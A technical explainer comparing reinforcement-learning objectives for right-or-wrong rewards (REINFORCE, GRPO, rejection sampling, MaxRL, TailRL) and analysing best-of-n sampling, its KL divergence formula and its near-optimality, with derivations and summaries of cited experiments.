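For a given prompt, the gradients of filtered fine-tuning and of a forward KL fit differ by a factor equal to the pass rate. Across many prompts of varying difficulty, this factor determines how much each prompt influences training. When every reward is 0 or 1, several popular methods differ mainly in this factor.

### The function behind each method

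From here on, p is the current policy's pass rate on a prompt, which is the total probability the policy assigns to correct responses. It equals the mean reward. For now there is no KL penalty.

In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) consider methods that sample M responses to a prompt, give each response y a coefficient, and update the model along the average of the coefficient times ∇log π(y). They prove that if a response's coefficient depends only on whether it is correct and how many of the others are correct, the expected update is the gradient of some function h(p), where p is the model's probability of answering the prompt correctly.

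To see why, take one response and suppose that s of the others are correct. Let its coefficient be b if it is correct and a if it is wrong, where both may depend on s. Since π(y)·∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y), its expected contribution is

b·∇p + a·∇(1 − p) = (b − a)·∇p

Averaging over s gives w(p)∇p, which is the gradient of h(p), where h is a function with slope w. If correct responses always get a larger coefficient than incorrect ones, h increases with p. Over a whole training set, the method maximises the average of h(p), weighting each prompt's ∇p by w(p).

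REINFORCE uses coefficients of 1 and 0, so w is 1 and h(p) is p. RLOO, a common variant, subtracts the average reward of the other samples from each reward. This lowers a and b equally, so RLOO also maximises p.

Per-prompt rejection sampling averages ∇log π(y) over the correct responses to each prompt. Its function is log p, and the proof takes three lines:

∇log p = ∇p / p

= Σ π(y)·∇log π(y) / p, summing over correct responses

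= E[ ∇log π(y) | y is correct ]

A program that keeps sampling until it has a set number of correct responses therefore has an average update that follows the gradient of log p exactly. If it draws only M responses and skips the prompt when all of them fail, the weight on the gradient of p is (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p instead of 1/p.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). With large groups, GRPO therefore weights the prompt's gradient of p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the slope of 2·arcsin √p.

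The table gives the weights for prompts with pass rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Method | Function | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2·arcsin √p | 2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Per-prompt rejection sampling | log p | 2 | 10 | 1.1 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because the learning rate can absorb a common factor. The prompt at 0.1 counts five times as much as the one at 0.5 under log p, and 1.7 times as much under GRPO. GRPO gives the same extra weight to a prompt that the model has nearly mastered, as *CurveRL* (2026) notes.

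These differences are smaller when each prompt has few samples. With eight samples per prompt, the weights at success rates of 0.5 and 0.1 are 1.9 and 2.3 for GRPO, and 2.0 and 5.7 for per-prompt rejection sampling. With two samples, GRPO weights prompts the same way as REINFORCE. None of the methods can learn from a prompt that the model never solves, and Davis and Recht stress that no refinement of the policy gradient changes this.

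### Does GRPO favour hard prompts or easy ones?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, conclude that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, including GRPO, is biased towards easier questions. This is consistent with the table, because they measure weights relative to ∇log p, while the table's weights are relative to ∇p. Since ∇p = p·∇log p, their weights for the prompts with p = 0.5 and p = 0.1 are 0.5 and 0.1 under REINFORCE, and 1 and 0.33 under GRPO. GRPO therefore gives hard prompts more relative weight than REINFORCE does, but less than maximising log p would.

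The size of a step also depends on ∇p, which is usually small for a hard prompt. Suppose each prompt has one adjustable number, the log-odds of a correct answer. For the prompts with p = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the steps are then 0.25 and 0.09 under REINFORCE, 0.50 and 0.30 under GRPO, and 0.50 and 0.90 under log p. Only log p moves the harder prompt further than the easier one. The general formula in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) also makes the log p update proportional to 1 − p.

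### Same optimum, different models

If the model can set its distribution for each prompt independently, the same policy maximises all three functions. Each function increases with p, so the best policy answers every prompt correctly every time. Davis and Recht compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which give comparable results when there is enough data. They add that with only one prompt, maximising any increasing function is the same problem.

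The methods produce different models if training stops early. In the log-odds example, suppose we stop when the easier prompt has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. The harder prompt, which started at 0.1, has then reached 0.5 under REINFORCE and GRPO, and 0.86 under log p.

When a model is too limited to solve every prompt, the choice of objective can change which policy is best. Suppose a model cannot tell two prompts apart, so it gives both the same distribution over answers. The prompts have different correct answers, and the first makes up 60% of the training set and the second 40%. REINFORCE ends with a policy that always gives the first prompt's answer. GRPO does the same in the large-group limit, because arcsin √q and arcsin √(1 − q) add up to the same constant for every q, so shifting probability towards the more common prompt's answer always helps. The policy that maximises average log p gives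 the two answers 60% and 40% of the time. Its average pass rate is 52%, compared with 60% for the other policy, but with ten attempts per prompt it solves 99.8% of prompts, while the other policy still solves 60%.

The sum of log p over a set of prompts is the logarithm of the probability of getting them all right with one attempt each. A developer would prefer to maximise p if the average score is what matters, and log p if the model must not fail any prompt completely.

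A KL penalty also gives the objectives different optima, even for an unlimited model. Maximising p minus the penalty multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β) on every prompt, which is 7.4 at β = 0.5. If log p replaces p, the factor becomes exp(1/(βp)), where p is the pass rate at the optimum, so the logarithm acts like a weaker penalty on harder prompts. At the same β, a prompt that starts with a pass rate of 0.1 ends at 0.68 with log p and 0.45 with p, while one that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.90 and 0.88 respectively.

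Maximising log p also does not preserve variety among correct answers. On fresh samples, it minimises the failure term of the forward KL divergence but not the term that preserves the odds among correct answers, so log p is the same however a given total probability is divided among them.

### Pooling the correct samples

In most filtered fine-tuning, the developer pools the correct responses to all prompts into one data set and weights them equally. Zhou and colleagues show that this multiplies each prompt's forward KL gradient by that prompt's pass rate, which gives the same weighting as REINFORCE at the first step.

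Suppose we sample 100 responses to each of two prompts and keep the correct ones, 50 for the first prompt and 10 for the second. For each prompt, ∇p is the pass rate times the average gradient over its correct responses. Adding the gradients of all 60 examples therefore gives, on average, 100 times the sum of the two ∇p, which is REINFORCE's update. Averaging within each prompt before adding gives the sum of the two ∇log p instead.

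As in reward-weighted regression, the match holds only for the first step, because training on the fixed data set keeps weighting prompts by their original pass rates. Limiting the number of responses per prompt moves pooled training towards log p. With ReST-EM's limit of ten, each of the two prompts in this example would supply ten responses. Whether filtered fine-tuning maximises something like p or something like log p can therefore depend on how the developer assembles the data.

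### Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the natural objective for right-or-wrong tasks is log p, where p is the model's probability of answering a prompt correctly, and calls methods that aim at this objective MaxRL. Ordinary supervised classification already maximises the log-probability of the correct label. The paper argues that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, researchers maximise p instead of log p only because they cannot differentiate through the sampling.

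The paper connects log p to repeated sampling through pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. All k responses fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The standard series for the logarithm is

log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ]

and differentiating it gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½·∇pass@2 + ⅓·∇pass@3 + …

REINFORCE keeps only the first term. The later terms matter most for hard prompts, because the k-th term contributes (1 − p)^(k−1) to the weight on ∇p. At p = 0.1 the contributions are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, adding up to 10. At p = 0.5 they shrink much faster and add up to 2.

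MaxRL requires only a very small code change from REINFORCE. Both methods add up ∇log π(y) over the correct responses among N samples, but REINFORCE divides the sum by N, while MaxRL divides it by the number of correct responses. MaxRL's expected result is exactly the gradient of the series cut off after N terms. More samples give REINFORCE a less noisy estimate of the same gradient, whereas in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to log p. Davis and Recht had already derived the same function for a finite number of samples. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* adds the connection to pass@k and a large set of experiments.

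The version used in those experiments also subtracts the mean reward, so each response gets the coefficient (r − mean)/mean. It skips prompts with no correct response, which cuts the series off one term earlier. If one response in eight is correct, that response gets a coefficient of 7 and the others get −1, compared with 2.65 and −0.38 in GRPO. Both methods weight the responses within a group in the same proportions and differ only in the size of the prompt's update.

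### Experiments with MaxRL

The experiments used fresh samples for every update, and the language-model runs had no KL penalty.

In the first experiment, a ResNet-50 network learned to classify ImageNet photographs from scratch. Here one can compute log p exactly, because it is the usual supervised objective. With about 1,000 or more samples per image, MaxRL closely matched supervised training. GRPO did worse, and REINFORCE hardly learned at all. REINFORCE's failure is weak evidence about prompt weighting, though. The untrained network gets every image right about 0.1% of the time, so at the start the factor 1/p enlarges all gradients by about the same amount, as a higher learning rate would. The researchers tried learning rates only up to ten times the one they used.

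The next experiments used two models. A 3-million-parameter model was trained to solve mazes, using a million different mazes. SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter language model, was trained on GSM8K's school mathematics problems for up to 50 passes through the data. The comparison included PKPO, which maximises pass@k directly, here with k = 16.

| Method | Maze, pass@1 | Maze, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
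|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 48.8% |
| PKPO | 74.5% | 77.9% | 30.7% | 75.9% |
| MaxRL | 84.4% | 94.3% | 33.2% | 83.4% |

GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 on GSM8K after about ten training passes. MaxRL was slower at first but overtook them after about thirty. In a separate maze comparison with larger batches, MaxRL with four samples per maze beat RLOO with 128, even on pass@1.

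RLOO did worse in that last result even though pass@1 is exactly what it maximises. The mazes were practically unlimited, so overfitting is unlikely to be the cause. RLOO probably got stuck before reaching its optimum. PKPO also scored below MaxRL on its own target, pass@16, with 53.6% against 60.3% on GSM8K. The advantage of log p here seems to come from how training progresses, which comparing the optima would not show.

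The largest runs trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem and 1,000 updates. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, MATH-500 and Minerva. Given many attempts, the models trained with MaxRL also solved more problems than before training in seven of the eight combinations of model and test, whereas those trained with GRPO tended to solve fewer.

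The headline claim of a 20-fold gain in test-time efficiency is based on how many samples the two models trained in these runs need to reach the same coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer). MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples on the four main tests, and up to 20.5 times fewer on four additional ones, so 20 is the top of the range. Users benefit only if they can recognise correct answers perfectly. The ratio also becomes very large when one model's coverage has levelled off. On GSM8K, for example, the GRPO model gained only three points between 128 and 1,024 samples, so a small difference in coverage would correspond to a large difference in samples.

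Without a checker, a user can take the most common of the sampled answers. With the 4-billion-parameter model, this scored 14.0% on BeyondAIME after MaxRL training and 7.0% after GRPO training. The gap was smaller on MATH-500, at 74.0% against 72.4%, and on AIME 2025 it was a single problem.

With 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the MaxRL model solved 27, while the base model and the GRPO model solved 23 each. The MaxRL model solved three problems that neither of the others did. The paper suggests that MaxRL can create abilities the base model lacked, and in support of this, the correct solutions to those three problems were very improbable under the other two models. But only 15 of more than 12,000 attempts at them succeeded, and because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, some may have been lucky guesses.

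### Is there a reason to prefer the logarithm?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any function to p itself, and expect the best choice to vary from task to task. They also question the appeal to maximum likelihood, because they think log p is a true likelihood only if each prompt has a single correct answer. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* avoids this objection by treating "the answer is correct" as the observed event, so that all correct solutions count together. That makes log p a legitimate log-likelihood, but it does not show that a developer should maximise it. *CurveRL* also describes the maximum-likelihood principle as a heuristic.

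The experimental evidence from other groups is mixed. *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) trained a model to write and solve formally checked programming problems, and adopted MaxRL's normaliser because of its mathematical form. Early runs showed no large or consistent difference between MaxRL's normaliser and GRPO's, but they were not a controlled comparison.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) found that two methods that reward the best of several samples scored higher than GRPO on pass@256 but lower on pass@1. Averaged over five mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 40.7% on pass@1 after GRPO, 39.9% after the paper's own method and 37.2% after PKPO. On pass@256, it scored 69.3% after GRPO, 74.3% after the paper's method and 70.6% after PKPO.

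*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) suggests an explanation for such losses in pass@1. All prompts train the same network, so giving more weight to hard ones lowers the average pass rate if they tend to conflict with the rest. The harm therefore depends on the mixture of prompts, which is consistent with Davis and Recht's expectation.

Davis and Recht's view is compatible with the MaxRL results. Their main argument concerns the optimum, and they say that the choice of function may affect the course of training. The case for log p is strongest when the model rarely succeeds at first and users can check many samples. If users see only one answer and most prompts are already of medium difficulty, there is much less reason to expect a gain.

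### Graded rewards

Many tasks have no clear line between right and wrong. For these, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests maximising the logarithm of the mean reward, but this changes only the weight of each prompt. Within a prompt, every response still counts in proportion to its reward. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, September 2026) proposes an extension that also changes the weights within a prompt.

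The TailRL method turns a graded reward into many right-or-wrong ones by checking whether the reward exceeds each of many thresholds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, averaging the probability of exceeding a threshold over all thresholds in that range gives the mean reward. TailRL averages the logarithm of this probability instead. When rewards are only 0 or 1, exceeding any threshold below 1 means getting a reward of 1, so the objective reduces to log p. The gradient is again a harmonic sum, with the expected highest reward among k samples in place of pass@k.

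In the four-answer example, the reference model exceeds a reward of 0 in 50% of cases, a reward of 1 in 20% and a reward of 2 in 5%. The weights for these three ranges of thresholds are the reciprocals, 2, 5 and 20. B exceeds only the lowest range and gets a weight of 2, C gets 2 + 5 = 7, and D gets 2 + 5 + 20 = 27. D therefore counts nearly four times as much as C. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which would weight B, C and D by 1, 2 and 3, it would count one and a half times as much. To estimate the weights from a batch, the program divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the samples that exceed it.

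Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that favouring some thresholds over others is equivalent to transforming the rewards first, so the choice of reward scale matters. With an unlimited model and no KL penalty, the optimal policy still gives the best answer every time.

In the maze experiments, TailRL learned from starting models that found a shortest path only 0.01% of the time, while GRPO and RLOO failed to. The methods performed similarly when the starting model succeeded more often. In another task, Qwen2.5 vision models with 3 and 7 billion parameters had to click on the right part of a screenshot. TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate with one attempt, but TailRL needed only 8 attempts with the smaller model and 4 with the larger one to match RLOO's success rate with 1,024.

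The methods differed most clearly when a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained to make slow C++ programs faster. The reward was the speed-up for a correct program and zero for an incorrect one, so copying the input reliably earned 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's programs were wrong and only 2.1% were both correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy, with over 98% of programs correct and a mean reward just below 1. The model trained with TailRL wrote more incorrect programs but reached a mean reward of 2.92. Picking the best of 1,024 programs gave an average speed-up of 7.7 times with TailRL and no speed-up with GRPO or RLOO.

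GRPO and RLOO therefore did badly even on mean reward, which RLOO is designed to maximise. Copying kept the policy from improving further, because once nearly every sample is a copy, the group contains no faster program to learn from.

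## Best-of-n sampling

Unlike the training methods above, best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged. It draws n samples from the reference model and picks the one with the highest reward. Generating each answer takes about n times as much compute, but there is no training run and no β to choose, because n alone sets the strength of the selection. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) cites several experiments in which best-of-n matched or beat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the trade-off between reward and divergence. Several equivalence results may explain why best-of-n does so well without a KL term, though they apply to different rewards and make different assumptions.

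### The distribution of the best response

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of each response. Imagine the possible responses laid along a line from 0 to 1 in order of reward, worst first, with each taking up a length equal to its reference probability. In the four-answer example, A covers 0 to 0.50, B covers 0.50 to 0.80, C covers 0.80 to 0.95 and D covers 0.95 to 1. Choosing a point on the line uniformly at random, and returning the response it falls on, is then the same as sampling from the reference model. Best-of-n chooses n points and returns the response under the rightmost one. All n points lie to the left of t with probability tⁿ, so the probability of returning y is

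π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Here F(y) is the probability that a reference sample has a reward no higher than y's, and F⁻(y) is the probability that its reward is strictly lower. For C at n = 4, this gives 0.95⁴ − 0.80⁴, or 0.405.

| n | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL(π_n‖π0) | log n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.390 | 0.263 | 0.098 | 1.21 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
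| 4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.405 | 0.185 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.028 | 0.412 | 0.560 | 2.53 | 1.70 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.038 | 0.962 | 2.96 | 2.79 | 3.17 |

Best-of-4 is close to the tilted distribution for β = 1 but not equal to it. The tilted distribution has a higher mean reward (1.76 against 1.71) and a lower divergence (0.53 nats against 0.57). At β = 1, best-of-4 therefore has a J of 1.15, which is 0.08 below the maximum. Its divergence from π* is also 0.08 nats.

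The formula assumes that no two responses have the same reward. If some do, and the program breaks ties at random, the tied responses keep the same probabilities relative to each other as under the reference model, as they do under π*.

Applying best-of-n repeatedly is equivalent to applying it once with a larger n. Best-of-2 squares F, so applying it again to its own output raises F to the fourth power, which is best-of-4. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to train a model in small steps.

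### The KL formula and its error

The last column of the table is a formula that many papers have used as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model. It comes from the same picture of points on a line. The rightmost of n points has density n·v^(n−1) at position v, and its divergence from a single uniform point is

∫ n·v^(n−1) · log( n·v^(n−1) ) dv = log n − (n−1)/n

because the average of log v for the rightmost point is −1/n. The formula grows slowly. It gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

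Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. The integral compares exact positions on the line, but a user sees only which response the point falls on. Within C's segment, for example, the rightmost point is more likely than a single uniform point to lie towards the upper end. The integral includes this difference in the divergence, although it has no effect on the output. For each response, the overcount is the probability that best-of-n returns it, times the divergence between the two distributions of position inside its segment. Neither factor can be negative, so the formula is never too low. At n = 4 the total overcount is 0.07 nats, and more than half of it comes from A, which has the longest segment.

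Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the true divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69 nats, and never exceeds it, while the formula grows without limit. In the four-answer example, the divergence can't exceed 3.00 nats, its value when D is returned every time, but the formula exceeds this from n = 54.

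The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two reference samples are identical. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is small when n²δ is much less than 1. A page of free text easily meets this condition for any practical n, but short factual answers often do not. With Google's Gemma 2 model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above the true value at about 20 samples.

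The formula greatly overestimates the divergence when nε is much greater than 1, where ε is the reference probability of the best response, because the true divergence cannot exceed log(1/ε). The true divergence can also rise in steps as n grows. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with five outputs, in which the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. At n = 100, best-of-n nearly always returns the second-best output, and the divergence is 1.4 nats, compared with 3.6 from the formula. The divergence stays near 1.4 until n is large enough that the samples are likely to include the best output.

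They also propose an estimator that uses the reference probability of the response best-of-n returned. It treats that response as one block at the top of the line and applies the smooth formula to everything below. In the four-answer example at n = 4, the estimator averages 0.61, while the true divergence is 0.57 and the smooth formula gives 0.64. Its average stayed at or above the true divergence in tens of thousands of random tests, but they have not proved that this always holds.

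The formula overstates the KL divergence, so older papers that plot reward against the formula's value place best-of-n too far to the right. The method's real trade-off between reward and KL divergence is at least as good as the plotted one.

### An exact optimum for a different reward

Sessa and colleagues rewrite the best-of-n distribution as a reweighting of the reference model. Since F(y) − F⁻(y) is π0(y), factorising the difference of two n-th powers gives

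π_n(y) = π0(y) · F(y)^(n−1) · (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(n−1)),  with ρ = F⁻(y)/F(y)

This has the form π0(y)·exp(R(y)/β), with β = 1/(n−1) and

R(y) = log F(y) + 1/(n−1) · log(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(n−1))

So best-of-n sampling draws from exactly the distribution that maximises mean R minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. A larger n corresponds to a smaller β. For example, n = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3.

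The main term of R is the logarithm of the response's reward quantile, the share of reference samples that do no better. The other term corrects for the chance of drawing the same response more than once, and lies between 0 and (log n)/(n−1). If every response is very rare, ρ is close to 1 for nearly all of them, so the correction is nearly constant and barely affects the distribution, but it matters a great deal with only four answers. At n = 4, R is −0.69 for A, 0.05 for B, 0.33 for C and 0.44 for D. Leaving out the correction would change the four probabilities from 0.06, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.19 to 0.16, 0.39, 0.33 and 0.13, a visibly weaker selection.

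Unlike the original rewards, the values of R are unevenly spaced. R rises by 0.74 from A to B but by only 0.11 from C to D. This is why best-of-4 returns both A and D less often than the tilted distribution for β = 1 (6% against 15% for A, and 19% against 29% for D). In general, log F differs much more between bad and median responses than between median and excellent ones. It rises by 3.9 from the 1st percentile to the median, but by only 0.69 from the median to the top.

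Any policy that gives every response a positive probability is the KL-regularised optimum for some reward, as Chijiwa and colleagues showed for fine-tuned models, so best-of-n had to be exactly optimal for some reward. The result is informative because this reward is simple and, apart from the correction, the same for every n. However, it is defined relative to the reference model, so it differs from the original r that a developer may want to maximise.

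Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, establish when the two targets coincide. They assume that two responses almost never have the same reward and treat a response as a single draw. Best-of-n then equals a tilted distribution for the original reward only if that reward is already a log-quantile, up to scale and a constant:

r(y) = b + k·log F(y)

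In that case, best-of-n is the tilted distribution with β = k/(n−1). These rewards are most common just below a maximum b and become exponentially rarer further down. The theorem requires a continuous range of rewards, but best-of-n can come very close to the tilted distribution in a finite model. For d equally likely responses with log-quantile rewards, the divergence between the two is about n/(8(n−2)d²). With 100 responses and n = 4, that is 0.000025 nats.

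With other reward distributions, best-of-n gets less reward than the maximum possible at the same KL divergence. If the rewards of reference samples are normally distributed, a tilted distribution raises the mean by √(2·KL) standard deviations. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats and raises the mean by 1.03 standard deviations, while a tilted distribution with the same divergence raises it by 1.13. At n = 1,000, the figures are 3.24 and 3.44. The shortfall is 6% to 9%, and a real training run could lose more than that through imperfect optimisation.

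Right-or-wrong rewards fall outside the theorem, because many responses have the same reward. For a single prompt, best-of-n with random tie-breaking is then an exact optimum for the original reward. Like a tilted distribution, it changes only the odds of success, and its success rate is pass@n. If q is the reference model's failure rate, best-of-n multiplies the odds of success by

1 + 1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/q^(n−1)

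and setting this equal to exp(1/β) gives the matching β. At n = 4, the odds rise by a factor of 4.7 for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1, 15 for a pass rate of 0.5 and 1,111 for a pass rate of 0.9. The corresponding values of β are 0.64, 0.37 and 0.14. No single KL penalty therefore reproduces best-of-n across a set of prompts. It behaves like a penalty that is weaker on easier prompts.

### Nearly the best possible win rate

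Suppose a developer cares only about how often the new response beats one from the reference model. A response beats a random reference sample with a probability equal to its quantile, so the win rate of a policy is its mean quantile. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, use this to find the best policy. Maximising the win rate at a fixed KL divergence is KL-regularised reward maximisation with the quantile as the reward, so its solution is

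π(y) = π0(y) · exp( c·F(y) ) / Z

for some positive c. Best-of-n tilts by the logarithm of F and this policy tilts by F itself.

To compare them, Gui and colleagues assume that rewards are continuous, which is a good approximation when every response is improbable. Best-of-n then beats the reference model with probability n/(n+1). If we draw n + 1 samples from the reference model and give n to best-of-n and the last to its opponent, each sample is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n+1). Under the same assumption, the divergence is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. At n = 2, best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the best policy with the same divergence wins 67.6%. At n = 4 the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%, and at n = 8 they differ by less than 0.1 points. The shortfall of best-of-n is below one percentage point for every n.

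When there are few possible responses, ties and repeated samples lower the win rate. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate is at most n/(n+1) in general, counting each tie as half a win. In the four-answer example, best-of-4 wins 77.6% of the time instead of 80%. A comparison of three policies with the same divergence of 0.57 nats shows that best-of-4 still comes close to the optimum.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | Win rate |
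|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.405 | 0.185 | 1.71 | 77.6% |
| Tilted by reward | 0.138 | 0.232 | 0.326 | 0.305 | 1.80 | 76.7% |
| Tilted by quantile | 0.082 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.213 | 1.75 | 77.8% |

Tilting by the reward gives the highest mean reward and the lowest win rate. A comparison of best-of-n with reinforcement learning can therefore favour either method, depending on whether it uses mean reward or win rate, even if both methods work perfectly.

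Best-of-n can achieve a nearly optimal win rate even when its distribution differs noticeably from the optimal one. Beirami and colleagues give an example with three responses, which the reference model produces with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. Best-of-4 changes these to 0.01, 0.65 and 0.34, which gives a win rate of 71.7%. The policy with the highest win rate at the same divergence has probabilities 0.04, 0.55 and 0.41, and its win rate is 72.4%.

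The result does distinguish best-of-n from simple filtering, which wins less often at the same divergence but needs fewer samples on average for a given win rate. Beirami and colleagues also analyse a filtering procedure that keeps drawing until a response reaches a reward threshold. If a share s of reference samples reaches it, the divergence is log(1/s) and the win rate is 1 − s/2. With continuous rewards, this procedure wins 74% of the time at the divergence of best-of-4, which wins 80%. With a threshold that takes four draws on average, it wins 87.5% of the time, at a divergence of 1.39 nats.

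### Long responses and very large n

Yang and colleagues compare best-of-n with the optimum for the original reward, without replacing it by a quantile. They consider responses of m tokens, where the model draws every token independently from the same distribution and the reward is the sum of a fixed score for each token. The KL budget is δ nats per token, or mδ in total, and the optimal policy is the tilted distribution that uses exactly this budget. For best-of-n they set n = exp(mδ). Since its divergence is at most log n, it stays within the same budget. They prove that as m grows,

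KL(π_n‖π*) / m → 0

The proof depends on how rare high rewards are. In a long response of m independent tokens, the average score per token is almost always close to its mean, and the probability of an average as high as s shrinks roughly like exp(−m·I(s)), where I(s) is the smallest divergence per token that a policy needs to reach a mean score of s. The best of exp(mδ) samples should therefore have an average score s with I(s) = δ. This is also the highest mean score that any policy can reach with δ nats per token, so best-of-n and π* have the same reward per token in the limit. Closeness in reward then implies closeness in distribution, because a policy that keeps within the budget and has a mean reward within ε of the optimum has a divergence from π* of at most ε/β, by the same algebra that links J to KL(π‖π*).

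The divergence per token between best-of-n and the optimal policy vanishes in the limit, but the total need not. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens is good with probability 0.4, and the reward is the number of good tokens. Raising the share of good tokens to 0.5 requires a divergence from the base model of 0.0204 nats per token, or 20.4 in total, so the matching n is about 730 million. The optimal policy produces 500 good tokens, give or take 16, while the best of 730 million samples has about 494, give or take 3. Per token the two are almost the same, but the best sample's reward varies much less. The total divergence between them is about 1.2 nats and slowly increases with length.

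The example also shows that the theorem applies far from practice, since nobody draws hundreds of millions of responses to a prompt. With n = 100, the total KL divergence is under 5 nats, however long the response. Best-of-n also loses the independence between tokens that π* keeps. Yang and colleagues work through two-token responses in which the highest-scoring token has a probability of 0.2. Under best-of-2, that token fills both positions 7.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% for independent tokens with the same individual frequencies.

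For moderate n, they tested numerically how close best-of-n comes to the optimum at the same KL budget, using random reference distributions and rewards for single-token responses. With more than 1,000 possible tokens, the divergence between the two never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible tokens, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The rewards were logarithms of random probabilities. The logarithm of a uniform random number has the distribution that Balasundaram and Rameshwar later identified as the case of equality, so the test may have favoured close agreement.

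Independent tokens are a poor model of language. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the theorem to sources with memory, in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones and the reward is a sum of scores for neighbouring contexts. With n = exp(mδ), the divergence per token again tends to zero. Sources with memory are more realistic, since a language model does choose each token from a limited context. The assumption about the reward is harder to defend. A sum of local scores can describe a penalty for repetition or rude words, but not the correctness of a proof, where one wrong step near the end changes the reward of the whole response.

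### What ranking discards

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. If D's reward were 30 instead of 3, the tilted distribution for β = 1 would return D almost every time, but best-of-4 would still return it 18.5% of the time. If the rewards were 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the tilted distribution would be almost identical to the reference model because the rewards barely differ. Best-of-4 would still have a KL divergence of 0.57 nats from the reference model, and would raise the expected reward by only 0.01.

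This matters most when divergence is averaged over several prompts. Suppose a second prompt has the same four probabilities as the first but rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.57 nats on each prompt and an average reward of 0.94. A KL-regularised policy with the same average divergence has 1.12 nats on the first prompt and 0.01 on the second, and its average reward is 1.16. The win rate does not reflect this difference, because it counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. Best-of-n can therefore be near-optimal on each prompt and still distribute divergence poorly across prompts.

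Whether ignoring the sizes of rewards is a defect depends on what those sizes mean. Gui and colleagues argue that when a reward comes only from people's choices between pairs of responses, only the order can be trusted, so the win rate is a natural goal. They accept that the win rate is unsuitable when rewards have an absolute scale. If the reward is the running time of a program or the money a decision saves, a policy that ignores the size of the gain optimises the wrong objective. The answer is less clear with a learned reward model, and Sessa and colleagues conjecture that ignoring the sizes makes best-of-n more robust to flaws in the reward.

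Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, takes the sizes of the rewards into account. It draws n responses, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. With β fixed and n increasing, it approaches the tilted distribution π*, for the same reason that weighting a large batch by exp(r/β) does. A small n limits how closely it can match π*. For example, four samples include D only 18.5% of the time, so soft best-of-4 cannot return D more often than that at any β, although π* at β = 1 gives D a probability of 29%.

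Khalaf and colleagues propose another variant, best-of-Poisson, which keeps the ranking and makes n random. The program draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and uses the result as n. Averaging over n turns the powers of the quantile into something close to an exponential, since the density at quantile u becomes

(μu + 1) · exp( μ(u − 1) )

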